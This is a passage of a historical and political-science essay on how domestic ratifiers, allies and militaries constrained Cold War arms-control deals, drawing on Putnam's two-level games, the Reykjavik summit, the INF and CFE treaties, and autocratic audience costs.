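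The Senate tried to reduce such problems by involving senators earlier. In 1985, as new arms talks opened in Geneva, the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders, Bob Dole and Robert Byrd, set up the Arms Control Observer Group. About a dozen senators from both parties, including Nunn and Lugar, received regular briefings and visited Geneva, where they could meet Soviet negotiators informally. The senators did not negotiate, but they could raise objections while American negotiators could still change the draft, and they would know enough to vouch for the treaty when it reached the Senate.

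The Senate then approved the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5, and START I by 93 to 6 in October 1992. But Republican presidents had signed both treaties, and hawks would probably have supported them without the group. Senators who had observed the talks also still made demands after the treaties were signed. In the spring of 1988, Nunn helped hold up the intermediate-range treaty until the two governments confirmed in writing that it covered missiles carrying future kinds of weapon, such as lasers.

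Such a group is probably most useful with senators who hesitate because they lack information. It is less useful with those who want more in return for their votes or prefer no treaty. The original group had become largely inactive by the late 1990s, and in 1999 the Senate replaced it with the National Security Working Group, which had a wider remit. Kyl helped lead the new group during the New START negotiations and followed the treaty from the start, but he voted against it.

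## The case for moving ahead of opinion at home

A president who wins an endorsement by meeting the endorser's demands treats those demands as fixed. Putnam also describes leaders who reached an international agreement first and then used it to change what their own countries would accept, as at the Bonn economic summit of 1978. Arms control is a harder test of this approach. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, although Reagan had not consulted his military chiefs or his allies about the idea.

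### The Bonn summit

In the mid-1970s the Western economies were struggling to recover from the first oil shock. The Carter administration wanted West Germany and Japan to spend more, so that their growth would help the other economies recover. The Germans and Japanese answered that careful governments should not have to rescue spendthrifts, and Chancellor Schmidt complained about American oil imports and the falling dollar.

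The governments traded commitments at Bonn. Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda of Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam reports that the governments carried out almost all of these commitments. In April 1979 Carter chose to free oil prices gradually, on a timetable that ran to October 1981, well past the next presidential election.

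Putnam explains the bargain partly by what he calls synergistic linkage, in which an international deal creates a choice that domestic politics could not offer. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators oppose freeing oil prices, but 15 of them represent districts with export factories. Those 15 would accept higher oil prices in return for more export jobs, but they cannot pass a law that makes West Germans buy more American goods. If the president obtains a West German promise to spend more, the 15 change their votes and the measure passes 55 to 45, even though nobody has come to like higher oil prices.

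He also describes "reverberation", in which foreign pressure strengthens people at home who already want the policy. In early 1978 officials in Schmidt's office were privately arguing for a stimulus, but they had little hope of overcoming opposition from the finance ministry, the central bank and the Free Democrats in the governing coalition. Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers knew that he was letting others push him into a policy he wanted. In Tokyo the trade ministry and some business groups used American demands against the finance ministry. One finance official attributed the result 70 percent to foreign pressure and 30 percent to internal politics. American negotiators also invited other governments to press Washington harder about its oil imports.

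Foreign pressure can work in this way because offending other countries is damaging and because many people are unsure which policy is right. One German official came to support the stimulus after the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers, backed it.

Putnam admits it is hard to prove what the three governments would have done without the summit. The American case also fits the voting example only loosely, because Carter freed oil prices by administrative decision and so had to overcome his own political advisers more than Congress.

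Reverberation should be weaker in arms control. Putnam expects it more often in economic talks than in military ones, and more often between countries with close relations. Pressure from an adversary can cause a backlash, because people who distrust a foreign government may oppose a policy because that government approves of it. An American president would therefore have trouble winning Senate votes for a treaty by saying that Moscow wants it.

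### How allies and protesters shaped the zero option

Leaders also face pressure from allies. In December 1979 NATO decided to answer the Soviet SS-20 by placing 572 new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and to offer Moscow talks at the same time. Every NATO government except France formally agreed that the missiles were necessary. But as *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* points out, they lacked the political will to rule out the "zero option", under which arms control would make the missiles unnecessary.

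Huge protests followed in Western Europe. Schmidt's government, which faced a revolt in its own parties, lobbied Washington throughout 1981 for the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its own. Reagan made that offer in November. Several officials who favoured it expected Moscow to refuse, and Moscow rejected it for years.

Knopf (1993), in *Beyond two-level games*, uses these talks to argue that Putnam's model is missing two things. One is a third level of bargaining, among allies. Putnam does discuss extra levels, but as further steps in ratification at home. West Germany was neither a party to the Soviet-American talks nor part of American domestic politics, yet its government strongly influenced what the United States proposed.

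Knopf also criticizes Putnam's model for leaving most of the contact between countries to the chief negotiators. He distinguishes three other kinds of contact. Private groups can work with private groups abroad. Part of one government can work with part of another, as Schmidt's officials did with sympathetic Americans. Private citizens in one country can also affect the debate among officials in another, which Knopf calls a cross-level connection. European protesters did this when their marches strengthened the American officials who wanted to make a dramatic offer.

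Knopf interviewed 23 American officials about domestic influences on arms control, and 17 of them brought up the intermediate-range talks or European pressure without his asking. This suggests the pressure mattered, but not how much. The protesters did not control the result. The historian E. P. Thompson, a leading campaigner, welcomed the zero option but wanted much more, and the American missiles began to arrive in 1983 anyway. But the protests and the allies did bring about a proposal years before both governments could accept it.

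### Two days at Reykjavik

Gorbachev suggested the Reykjavik meeting in a letter of September 1986. American officials expected it to prepare for a later summit in the United States. A White House expert predicted that Gorbachev would be coy, according to *The Reykjavik File*, a collection of documents from both sides (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006). But Gorbachev had told his staff to prepare proposals with "breakthrough potential", and he went over them with the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on 8 October.

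Gorbachev presented his proposals on the morning of Saturday 11 October. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit, he offered to cut both countries' strategic arms by half and to remove their longer-range intermediate missiles from Europe. In return, both countries would promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years and would keep any work on space-based missile defences inside laboratories. The laboratory limit targeted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that Reagan had announced in 1983 in the hope of making missiles useless. Reagan called the proposals very encouraging but objected to the limit on testing.

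That evening the two leaders sent experts to work through the night. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, led the Soviet team, and Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator, led the American one. They agreed on much of what a 50 percent cut would mean, including limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers on each side, but they could not agree on missile defence. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told Nitze that the American position required "an exceptional level of trust". On Sunday morning the leaders agreed that each country could keep 100 intermediate-range warheads outside Europe, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones at home.

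The meeting was due to end at lunchtime on Sunday, but the foreign ministers met at about two o'clock to look for a formula on missile defence, and the leaders returned at 3:25. The Americans proposed to eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles within ten years. Gorbachev read out a counterproposal to eliminate all strategic arms, including bombers. After an hour they broke off, and at 5:30 Reagan came back with what he called his final effort. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1986) contains the written texts. The table also includes Gorbachev's spoken addition about the years after 1996.

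| | Gorbachev's proposal | Reagan's final proposal |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 1991 | Cut strategic arms by half | The same |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate all strategic arms | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
| Missile-defence work during the ten years | Test space components only in laboratories | Research, develop and test whatever the ABM Treaty permits |
| After ten years | Negotiate a solution | Either side may deploy defences, unless both agree otherwise |

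The second row mattered because the United States was stronger in bombers and cruise missiles, which Reagan's text would have left in place after 1996. But when Gorbachev insisted on including bombers, Reagan quickly gave way and said he would not mind eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied that they could do that, and Secretary of State George Shultz urged them to go ahead.

Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on the word "laboratories". Gorbachev noticed that it had disappeared from the American text and asked whether the omission was deliberate, and Reagan said it was. The two governments disagreed about what the ABM Treaty permitted, so a promise to respect it would have settled little. Reagan wanted defences as insurance in case someone rebuilt missiles later, and compared them to the gas masks that countries had kept after banning chemical weapons. He offered to share the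 technology, but Gorbachev did not believe him and said the Americans would not even share milking machines.

Both men also talked about their own ratifiers. According to the American record in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1986), Reagan suggested that each could save face at home, Gorbachev by reporting that he had won his ten years and Reagan by reporting that he had kept his pledge not to give up SDI. Gorbachev answered that a side that felt it had lost would undermine the agreement after ratifying it. Near the end, Reagan said his conservative critics were already attacking him, and Gorbachev said people in Moscow would call him a fool if he allowed tests in space. Reagan asked him to accept the American text as a favour. Gorbachev said it was a matter of principle, and they left just before seven o'clock.

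Reagan had made the pledge himself and believed in it. Congress had not forced him to make it. Many members of Congress wanted strict limits on SDI tests, and in 1987 they wrote such limits into the defence budget. As with Wilson in 1919, the leader's own preferences ruled out terms that many ratifiers would have accepted.

Gorbachev soon softened his position, telling the Politburo on 30 October that he could allow testing in the air and at ground sites, but still not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton write that by then he had largely accepted Reagan's formula. Their claim seems too strong, because Reagan's officials claimed the right to test in space. But Gorbachev's shift does suggest that another day of talks might have narrowed the gap.

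### The chiefs work out the cost

Reagan's aides began to retreat almost at once. Ten days after the summit, the State Department told its negotiators in Geneva to avoid discussing the details of the American proposals. On 3 November Reagan signed a directive that kept the goal of eliminating ballistic missiles but left out what he and Shultz had said about eliminating all nuclear weapons.

The directive also called for the Joint Chiefs of Staff to plan for a world without ballistic missiles. Their chairman, Admiral William Crowe, told a House committee that month that Reagan had made his offer without military advice and that the offer had caused "real concern" in the Pentagon, the Christian Science Monitor reported in *Quick study under way on nuclear-missile ban*. The committee's Democratic chairman, Les Aspin, told Crowe that he should have been more assertive, according to the Los Angeles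 Times (1986). Crowe had to study the result of Reykjavik afterwards, although his Soviet counterpart, Akhromeyev, had negotiated there.

The chiefs met Reagan at the White House on 19 December. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* show that they accepted much of what the two leaders had discussed. Crowe said that removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe had "great promise" and that a 50 percent cut in strategic forces over five years would not endanger deterrence, but the chiefs had difficulty with the second five years.

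Each service chief explained what the loss of ballistic missiles would mean. General Larry Welch of the Air Force said the United States would need tens of billions of dollars' worth of additional bombers and cruise missiles to get through Soviet air defences. Admiral Carlisle Trost pointed out that many Soviet attack submarines spent their time guarding missile submarines and would be free for other missions. General John Wickham wanted to speed up the Army's modernisation, at a cost of $180 billion, and said the Army was short of 200,000 posts. General P. X. Kelley of the Marines reminded Reagan that American protection of allies had depended on ballistic missiles.

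Reagan assured the chiefs that he was not living in a dream world. He thought the Soviet Union would lose an arms race and that its leaders knew it. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said the country could afford stronger conventional forces but Congress would not vote for the money. In *Memorandum From the Vice President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Gregg)*, Gregg and Watson told Vice President Bush that the chiefs had never directly said they disagreed, "but the message was there".

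The chiefs were blunter in their written study, completed in 1987. Reagan had asked for a plan that would neither increase the risk to the country nor exceed the planned budget. Frank Carlucci, summarising the study for Reagan in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Carlucci)*, wrote that the chiefs could meet either condition but not both. Keeping the risk constant would cost about $390 billion more than planned by 1996, which was more than the Pentagon spent in a year. About $139 billion would pay for bombers, cruise missiles and other nuclear forces, $110 billion for defences against Soviet bombers, submarines and hidden missiles, and most of the rest for conventional forces.

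The chiefs had reason to choose cautious assumptions, since a high estimate would help stop a plan they disliked. They assumed, for example, that the Soviet Union would build up to about 450 bombers and put as many as 2,000 cruise missiles on submarines. Weinberger suggested in comments that the study overstated some of the risks. He argued that without Soviet missiles, and with strong air defences, the United States could limit the damage from a nuclear attack for the first time since the early 1960s. But he too thought the cost could not be met, because the plan needed a Congress willing to spend far more than any he had seen.

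The study recommended postponing the ten-year goal and pursuing the 50 percent cut. Carlucci advised Reagan to do no more work on abolishing ballistic missiles unless Moscow showed interest, and Reagan agreed. When Congress demanded its own report, Crowe gave Senator Nunn the same judgement in January 1988, in *Letter From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Crowe)*, and added that all the other chiefs shared it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iceland Offer Seen Leaving U.S. Vulnerable*, Nunn, who now chaired the Armed Services Committee, said that a president should get such advice before making far-reaching proposals.

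### Thatcher at Camp David

Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, later said that Reykjavik had felt like an earthquake. NATO relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation because the Soviet Union and its allies had larger conventional forces in Europe. Britain also planned to buy the American Trident, a submarine-launched ballistic missile, to carry its own nuclear warheads. If the United States gave up ballistic missiles, it was hard to see how Britain could keep its deterrent.

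Margaret Thatcher flew to Camp David on 15 November 1986 and left with a statement that Reagan had approved. It gave priority to an agreement on intermediate-range missiles, a 50 percent cut in strategic arms over five years and a ban on chemical weapons. It also confirmed that NATO would continue to rely on nuclear deterrence and that Britain would get Trident. The statement did not mention abolishing ballistic missiles.

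Thatcher had no vote on American policy, so in Putnam's terms she was not obviously a ratifier. She fits Knopf's third level better. Her visit had some effect on Reagan's position. In December he told the chiefs that he had discussed a new condition with her, which was that serious negotiations on chemical and conventional weapons would have to take place before anyone eliminated ballistic missiles.

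Other allies were uneasy even about the smaller agreement. General Bernard Rogers, the American commander of NATO's forces in Europe, argued publicly against giving up the new missiles before he retired in June 1987. He thought that because they could strike Soviet territory from Western Europe, they were a more believable deterrent than weapons based in the United States. West German conservatives feared that removing them would leave mostly short-range weapons, which would explode on German soil. But the allied governments had endorsed the zero option in 1981, when Moscow was sure to refuse it, and could hardly reject it now.

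### How the INF Treaty passed

Linking issues had helped leaders at Bonn by giving each of them something to show at home, but it prevented a deal at Reykjavik. Gorbachev insisted there that the Americans accept all of his proposals together, so the dispute over laboratories blocked cuts that both sides had agreed on. On 28 February 1987 he dropped the link and offered to sign a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

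The remaining obstacles were smaller. Gorbachev angered his own military by agreeing to eliminate shorter-range missiles as well, including the SS-23. In August Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap West Germany's 72 Pershing 1A missiles once the superpowers had destroyed theirs. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, everywhere in the world, and allowed each side to inspect the other's bases.

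The treaty had many advantages in the Senate. The Joint Chiefs endorsed it, allied governments asked for its approval, and the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles against 846 American ones. Reagan's reputation as a hawk reassured senators who might have distrusted a similar deal from a dove. Some prominent hawks objected, including Nixon and Kissinger, who had warned in a joint newspaper article in April 1987 that the deal could weaken Europe's defence.

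The longest argument in the Senate was about a different treaty, the ABM Treaty. In 1972 Nixon's officials had told senators that it banned developing and testing space-based defences, even those using new technology such as lasers. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed such tests. Its lawyers argued that Soviet negotiators had never clearly accepted the stricter reading, and that what officials had told the Senate did not settle the question. The same disagreement had made Reagan's last offer at Reykjavik unacceptable to Gorbachev.

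Nunn studied the negotiating record and rejected the new reading in three speeches in March 1987. He and other Democrats reasoned that senators could not know what they were approving if a president could later change what a treaty meant. They wanted assurance that the administration's testimony on the INF Treaty would bind future presidents.

The Senate approved the INF Treaty on 27 May 1988, with four Republicans and one Democrat voting against. Its resolution of ratification included a condition, associated with Senator Joseph Biden, that the United States would interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it when the Senate consented. No president could adopt a different reading without the approval of the Senate or Congress. Reagan objected that the condition could not alter his constitutional powers, but he ratified the treaty.

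### Did asking for too much help?

Historians often credit the summit with making the later treaties possible. Wilson, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume VI, Soviet Union*, writes that the two leaders "propelled" the INF and START negotiations at the summit. But the American military's views in December 1986 predict quite well which ideas survived.

| Idea discussed at Reykjavik | Joint Chiefs' view | What happened |
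|---|---|---|
| Remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe | Promising | INF Treaty, 1987 |
| Cut strategic arms by half | Acceptable | START, 1991, with somewhat smaller cuts |
| Eliminate ballistic missiles in ten years | Too risky or too expensive | Reagan stopped work on it in 1987 |
| Eliminate all nuclear weapons | Reagan did not ask them to plan for it | Reagan's directive left it out |

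There is also little sign that the summit made the first two ideas acceptable in Washington. The zero option had been American policy since 1981, and Reagan and Gorbachev had endorsed the principle of a 50 percent cut at Geneva in November 1985. Crowe did tell Reagan that the summit had made Americans and their allies look seriously at real reductions. The discussion of abolition also gave the chiefs a reason to recommend the 50 percent cut as the safer choice. This could have strengthened their support for the cut, but they might well have accepted it anyway.

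The public did not push Reagan towards abolition either. Polls after the summit showed broad approval of his conduct, and *Reykjavik, Iceland*, an index entry for the Congressional Record on govinfo, lists newspaper articles praising him for standing firm. The White House had worked hard to change the first impression of failure, and spokesmen could present the summit as a success at home partly because Reagan had refused to give up SDI.

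The summit probably did more to change the Soviet position. Gorbachev stopped demanding that British and French missiles count in the intermediate-range talks, and he accepted an American method of counting bombers. He had discussed some of these concessions with the Politburo beforehand, but he wanted a great breakthrough in return and had told his colleagues he did not want a partial agreement. A modest meeting like the one Shultz expected might not have led him to make them. Because he had made them in front of the world, he found them hard to withdraw, and he told an aide in November that the Soviet Union could not go "below Reykjavik".

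This supports a narrower version of the case for acting ahead of opinion. A sweeping offer can reveal that the other government will accept terms that were already acceptable at home. Bonn also shows that a leader can use an agreement to defeat opponents in his own government, but Schmidt had influential allies who wanted the same policy. Reagan had little such support for abolishing missiles in ten years. Even Weinberger, who had suggested giving up ballistic missiles in the summer of 1986, treated it as a distant goal once he saw what it would require.

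### If Reagan had accepted the word "laboratories"

Savranskaya and Blanton consider what might have happened if Gorbachev had simply accepted Reagan's offer to share SDI. They expect this would have provoked fierce opposition from the military and foreign policy establishment, but also overwhelming public support, especially in Europe. The same would probably have happened if Reagan had agreed to confine SDI testing to laboratories and the two leaders had announced the end of strategic arms by 1996.

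The support would have had to last for years, because officials would still have needed to turn a page of text into a treaty. START, which covered only the first half of the plan, was not signed until July 1991 and took until 2001 to carry out. Reagan's position was also weakening. In the November 1986 elections the Democrats won control of the Senate, with 55 seats, and the Iran-Contra scandal broke the same month. The scandal reduced his popularity and forced out John Poindexter, the national security adviser who had been leading the follow-up to Reykjavik.

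In the Senate, conservatives would have resented the limits on SDI. Nunn and other defence-minded Democrats would have called the chiefs to testify, and the chiefs would have asked for something like their $390 billion, far more than the $85 billion Obama promised for New START. Senators would also have asked why Britain, France and China could keep ballistic missiles when the United States could not. Being a hawk would not have helped Reagan with these objections, because they would have stood even if Moscow had complied perfectly.

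The administration might have saved part of the agreement by asking the Senate to approve only the first five years, with another vote before the second five. Gorbachev could reasonably have refused, since he would have received only half of what he had made concessions to get. If he had insisted on the whole package and the Senate had rejected it, the intermediate-range missile deal and the 50 percent cut would have failed along with abolition. He would then have had to explain the American refusal to generals who were already "hissing among themselves" about his concessions, as he told colleagues that December.

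## Whether leaders without an elected legislature need ratification

The generals who resented Gorbachev's concessions after Reykjavik had no vote on them. The Soviet parliament, the Supreme Soviet, did, but until Gorbachev's last years it approved whatever the Communist Party leadership proposed. If ratification meant only a free vote, Putnam's model would not cover the Soviet Union of that period or present-day China.

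Putnam defined ratification more broadly. He wrote that it "need not be 'democratic' in any normal sense", as long as one can count different kinds of power as if they were votes. That is a large assumption, because nobody can say how many marshals it takes to stop a treaty, as one can with senators.

### Japan's admirals and the London Naval Treaty

Putnam's example, which he mentions in one sentence, is the London Naval Treaty of 1930, in which Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan's naval staff had demanded at least 70 percent of American tonnage, both overall and in heavy cruisers. The delegates' compromise gave Japan just under 70 percent overall but only about 60 percent in heavy cruisers. To soften this, the Americans agreed to delay finishing three of their eighteen heavy cruisers so that Japan would stay near 70 percent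 in that class for most of the treaty's term.

Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi's party had just won a large majority in Japan's elected parliament, but the parliament did not ratify treaties. The emperor ratified them on the advice of the Privy Council, a body of appointed elders. The constitution also gave him supreme command of the armed forces, and supporters of Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief of the naval staff, argued that the cabinet had usurped that command by accepting a figure the staff had refused. Opposition politicians took up the argument because it hurt the government.

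Hamaguchi accepted the compromise anyway, and Katō resigned in June. The navy's senior officers consented in July on condition that the government make up the shortfall with weapons the treaty did not limit, such as aircraft. The Privy Council approved the treaty on 1 October. Six weeks later a nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station, and he died of the wound the following year. Officers who had backed the treaty then lost their posts. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the older Washington naval treaty.

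The admirals behaved much like the endorsers in the Senate. They could not stop the treaty, but they got a side payment for it, and their faction later gained enough power to undo it. Their refusal may also have helped the Japanese delegates win the delay in American cruiser building. The Americans could see this constraint because Japan's parties and newspapers argued about the 70 percent figure in public, but foreign governments could see much less of what Soviet officers would accept.

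### Gorbachev gives up the SS-23

Soviet marshals had no constitutional claim like Katō's, and the Party could dismiss them. *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), a CIA assessment, reports that the leadership removed Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, six months before Gorbachev took office because he had pressed too hard for military spending. The marshals' power came partly from knowing more about Soviet weapons than civilian officials did. During the first SALT talks, Ogarkov had asked an American delegate not to discuss those weapons in front of Soviet civilians.

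In a 1994 interview, *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations*, Oleg Grinevsky, who negotiated for Gorbachev on forces in Europe, described how the leadership settled arguments with the military. At weekends he brought proposals back from talks in Stockholm. If Marshal Akhromeyev, Ogarkov's successor, found one unacceptable, he would "explode" and say that it endangered the state. Gorbachev then mediated until everyone agreed. They accepted inspections of Soviet forces this way, and in August 1986 Akhromeyev himself went to Stockholm to announce the concession. Grinevsky was on the winning side of these arguments, and his memory is imperfect, since he wrongly calls Akhromeyev a member of the Politburo.

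Akhromeyev did not oppose disarmament in general. He and a small group in the General Staff had drafted Gorbachev's January 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons, which began with removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Many officers objected specifically to giving up the SS-23, a new and highly mobile missile that they called the Oka. Soviet officials put its range at 400 kilometres, below the INF Treaty's 500-kilometre threshold.

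Shultz asked Gorbachev to give up the SS-23 when they met in Moscow on 14 April 1987. Dobrynin, by then a senior Party official, recounts in his memoir that he and Akhromeyev had warned Gorbachev about this request in a memorandum. Gorbachev agreed to it anyway. When Akhromeyev asked why, Gorbachev said he had forgotten the warning. Akhromeyev suggested correcting the mistake while Shultz was still in Moscow, but Gorbachev refused because it would look as if his generals had overruled him.

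Dobrynin disliked much of what Gorbachev did, so his story, which makes Gorbachev look careless, should be treated with caution. The documents are consistent with part of his account. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified records, summarises the notes of the Politburo meeting two days later. Gorbachev told his colleagues that the conversation had been "good but empty", and the notes contain no mention of a specific concession on shorter-range missiles. He announced the decision to the Politburo only on 9 July, when he said that giving up such missiles would "deliver a blow" to an American plan to convert its Pershings and hand them to West Germany.

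Between those two meetings, the military lost much of its ability to resist. On 28 May a young West German, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, a leading opponent of the treaty, with Dmitry Yazov, less than seven weeks after agreeing to the treaty's hardest term. Few American presidents have been able to replace a leading opponent of a treaty that quickly.

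Formal ratification came last and decided little. *Arms Pact Will Save $80 Million, Soviet General Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that the treaty needed the consent of the Presidium, the Supreme Soviet's standing leadership. In February 1988 a special panel heard Akhromeyev and other officials, who all endorsed the treaty, according to *Pact to Free Troops, Save $80 Million, Soviet Military Says* (Los Angeles Times). The Soviet Union destroyed 239 SS-23s under the treaty.

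Gorbachev did not need the military's consent for this decision, but he had acted as though he might. He kept quiet in April, waited until NATO had adopted its own position in June, and then offered his colleagues a military reason for the concession. In a similar dispute at Vladivostok, Brezhnev had overruled Grechko by telephone. Both leaders could overrule a marshal's objection, but neither could be sure what the officers would do when they later had to carry out an agreement.

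### Tanks that joined the navy

The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) gave Soviet officers that opportunity. Twenty-two countries signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. It limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and required each country to get rid of anything above its limits there. Grinevsky recalled that only Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, really supported it, and that virtually everyone else opposed giving up an "overwhelming military advantage" in Europe.

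The army could keep weapons without breaking any rule if it moved them east of the Urals before the treaty applied. By its own count it moved about 57,000 pieces of equipment between January 1989 and the signing, nearly two-thirds of them into storage. Soviet officials said the moves were partly withdrawals that Gorbachev had announced at the United Nations in December 1988, and Shevardnadze had sent the American government detailed figures five weeks before the signing. American officials at first suspected that Moscow had left a further 20,000 to 40,000 pieces out of its declaration, but by January 1991 their intelligence estimate had fallen to between 2,000 and 3,000.

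Another Soviet move was much harder to defend. The day before the signing, delegates in Vienna exchanged lists of their forces. The Soviet lists showed that the General Staff had transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and given hundreds of tanks to a new coastal defence force. Soviet officials argued that the treaty did not cover naval units. The other 21 signatories replied that Article III counted every tank in the area apart from listed exceptions, and naval units were not among them.

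The table shows the main equipment still in dispute after the Soviet government corrected its figures in February 1991.

| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Later settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence forces | 813 | 972 | 846 | Equal cuts elsewhere |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | Equal cuts elsewhere |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | A cap, but no cuts |

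In December an American delegation had flown to Moscow, where Yazov refused to count any of the equipment. R. James Woolsey, the chief American negotiator, told him the United States would accept this "over my dead body". President Bush then held the treaty back from the Senate, and other governments also delayed ratification. Letters from Bush and visits by Secretary of State James Baker achieved little until late May 1991, when Gorbachev sent the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington with new proposals.

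In *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, Stanislav Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, writes that Gorbachev ordered Moiseyev "not to come home without this problem being resolved". The order is plausible, but Lunev gives no source for it. He also attributes the remark about a dead body to Yazov, and claims that an American officer advised Moiseyev to hide the divisions in the Interior Ministry. That advice would have made little sense, because Moscow soon promised to count equipment whichever organisation held it, with only a few stated exceptions.

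The signatories all settled the dispute through statements they made in Vienna on 14 June 1991. An American legal commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, explains how the drafters avoided making either government give up its reading of Article III. They placed the Soviet promises "outside the framework of the Treaty" but made them legally binding. They also coined a phrase for the disputed weapons, "in the Treaty-limited categories", that left open whether the treaty limited them.

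The Soviet Union could leave the units in the navy if it cut an equal number of weapons elsewhere, which came to 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Half of the tanks and artillery had to be eliminated within the treaty area. The rest could move east of the Urals, where the army would destroy the same number of other weapons. The Soviet Union could meet the requirement for 753 of the armoured vehicles by replacing the seats along one side with ammunition racks. Lawyers noticed that half of 933 tanks was 466.5, and the Soviet negotiators agreed to round up to 467.

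Bush sent the treaty to the Senate in July, and the United States ratified it before the end of the year. The Soviet government had also made a political promise, not a legal one, to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons already east of the Urals.

### Involuntary defection or a tactic?

American officials disagreed about the motive. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Tally of Weapons in Europe Questioned; Pact May Be in Danger* (1991), Pentagon officials tended to see "plain old chiseling" by the Soviet military. A State Department expert thought the General Staff wanted to remind Washington that the treaty left out navies at American insistence, and to keep as many weapons in Europe as it could now that the Warsaw Pact no longer protected the Soviet border.

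In both explanations, the military initiated the move. In Putnam's terms, it was involuntary defection only if Gorbachev could not have stopped it. That winter he may have thought he could not. Shevardnadze resigned on 20 December, warning of a coming dictatorship, and Gorbachev was relying on the army and the KGB to hold the country together. An open fight with Yazov over three divisions might have seemed too dangerous.

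But when Gorbachev insisted, the military gave way within weeks, although Yazov was still defence minister. By then, holding out meant losing the whole treaty and perhaps the START treaty too, at a time when Gorbachev wanted economic help from the West. This suggests that he could have made the military comply earlier but was unwilling to accept the consequences until other governments made refusal more damaging. In February, Soviet negotiators had offered not to repeat the manoeuvre if the three divisions could stay in the navy, which also looks more like bargaining than inability to comply.

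The dispute therefore fits neither of Putnam's categories well. The General Staff seems to have revised the treaty in its own favour while preparing to carry it out, and Gorbachev tolerated the revision until it threatened the agreement. None of these accounts establishes whether he knew about the reclassified divisions when he signed. If he did, the reclassification was probably his tactic as well as the General Staff's.

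In August 1991 Yazov joined the attempt to overthrow Gorbachev. The plotters mainly wanted to stop a new treaty among the Soviet republics, not to retaliate for arms control. Even so, the attempt shows that officers without a vote may refuse consent by trying to remove the leader. A leader may therefore hesitate to overrule a defence minister too often, even one he has the power to dismiss.

Foreign governments could handle the CFE dispute more easily than a rejection in the Senate. They saw the problem in the lists before anyone had ratified, and 21 countries could refuse to ratify until Moscow fixed it. They had this chance because tanks are large enough to count and the treaty required governments to declare them. An agreement without such declarations would give foreign governments no comparable warning.

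### What foreigners can see of an autocrat's constraints

A constraint improves a leader's terms only if the other government believes in it. In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks studied when an autocrat's constraints are believable. Audience costs are the punishment leaders suffer at home for backing down from a public threat. Scholars had usually assumed that elections make this punishment more likely and so make democratic threats more convincing.

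Weeks argued that an autocrat can face the same punishment only if other members of the elite can act together against the leader, they disapprove of backing down, and foreigners can see that they might punish the leader. She used data on military disputes to compare how often targets responded with force to challenges from different kinds of regime. Democracies had no significant advantage over most kinds of autocracy, including single-party states. Personalist dictators, who control promotions and the security services themselves, were less convincing.

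Downes and Sechser criticised the data behind much of this research in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). Many of the recorded disputes, such as clashes over fishing boats, contain no threat. When they examined actual threats, they too found no clear advantage for democracies, so their criticism weakens Weeks's evidence more than her conclusion. Weeks also studied threats, which differ from promises to limit weapons, though colleagues who could punish a leader for a bluff could presumably also do so for a bad concession.

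By her reasoning, China's leader has probably become harder to constrain. The national legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and in 2022 Xi filled the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's seven-man top body, with allies. He should find it easier than his predecessors did to get a deal accepted, but harder to persuade an American president that colleagues will not let him concede more.

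Jessica Chen Weiss, in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), described how nationalist protests can constrain an authoritarian government. Protests are dangerous to the government because the crowds may turn against it, and dispersing them makes it look unpatriotic. Allowing protests therefore makes it harder for the government to compromise, and foreigners can see that it has accepted this constraint. Preventing them signals that the government wants to settle.

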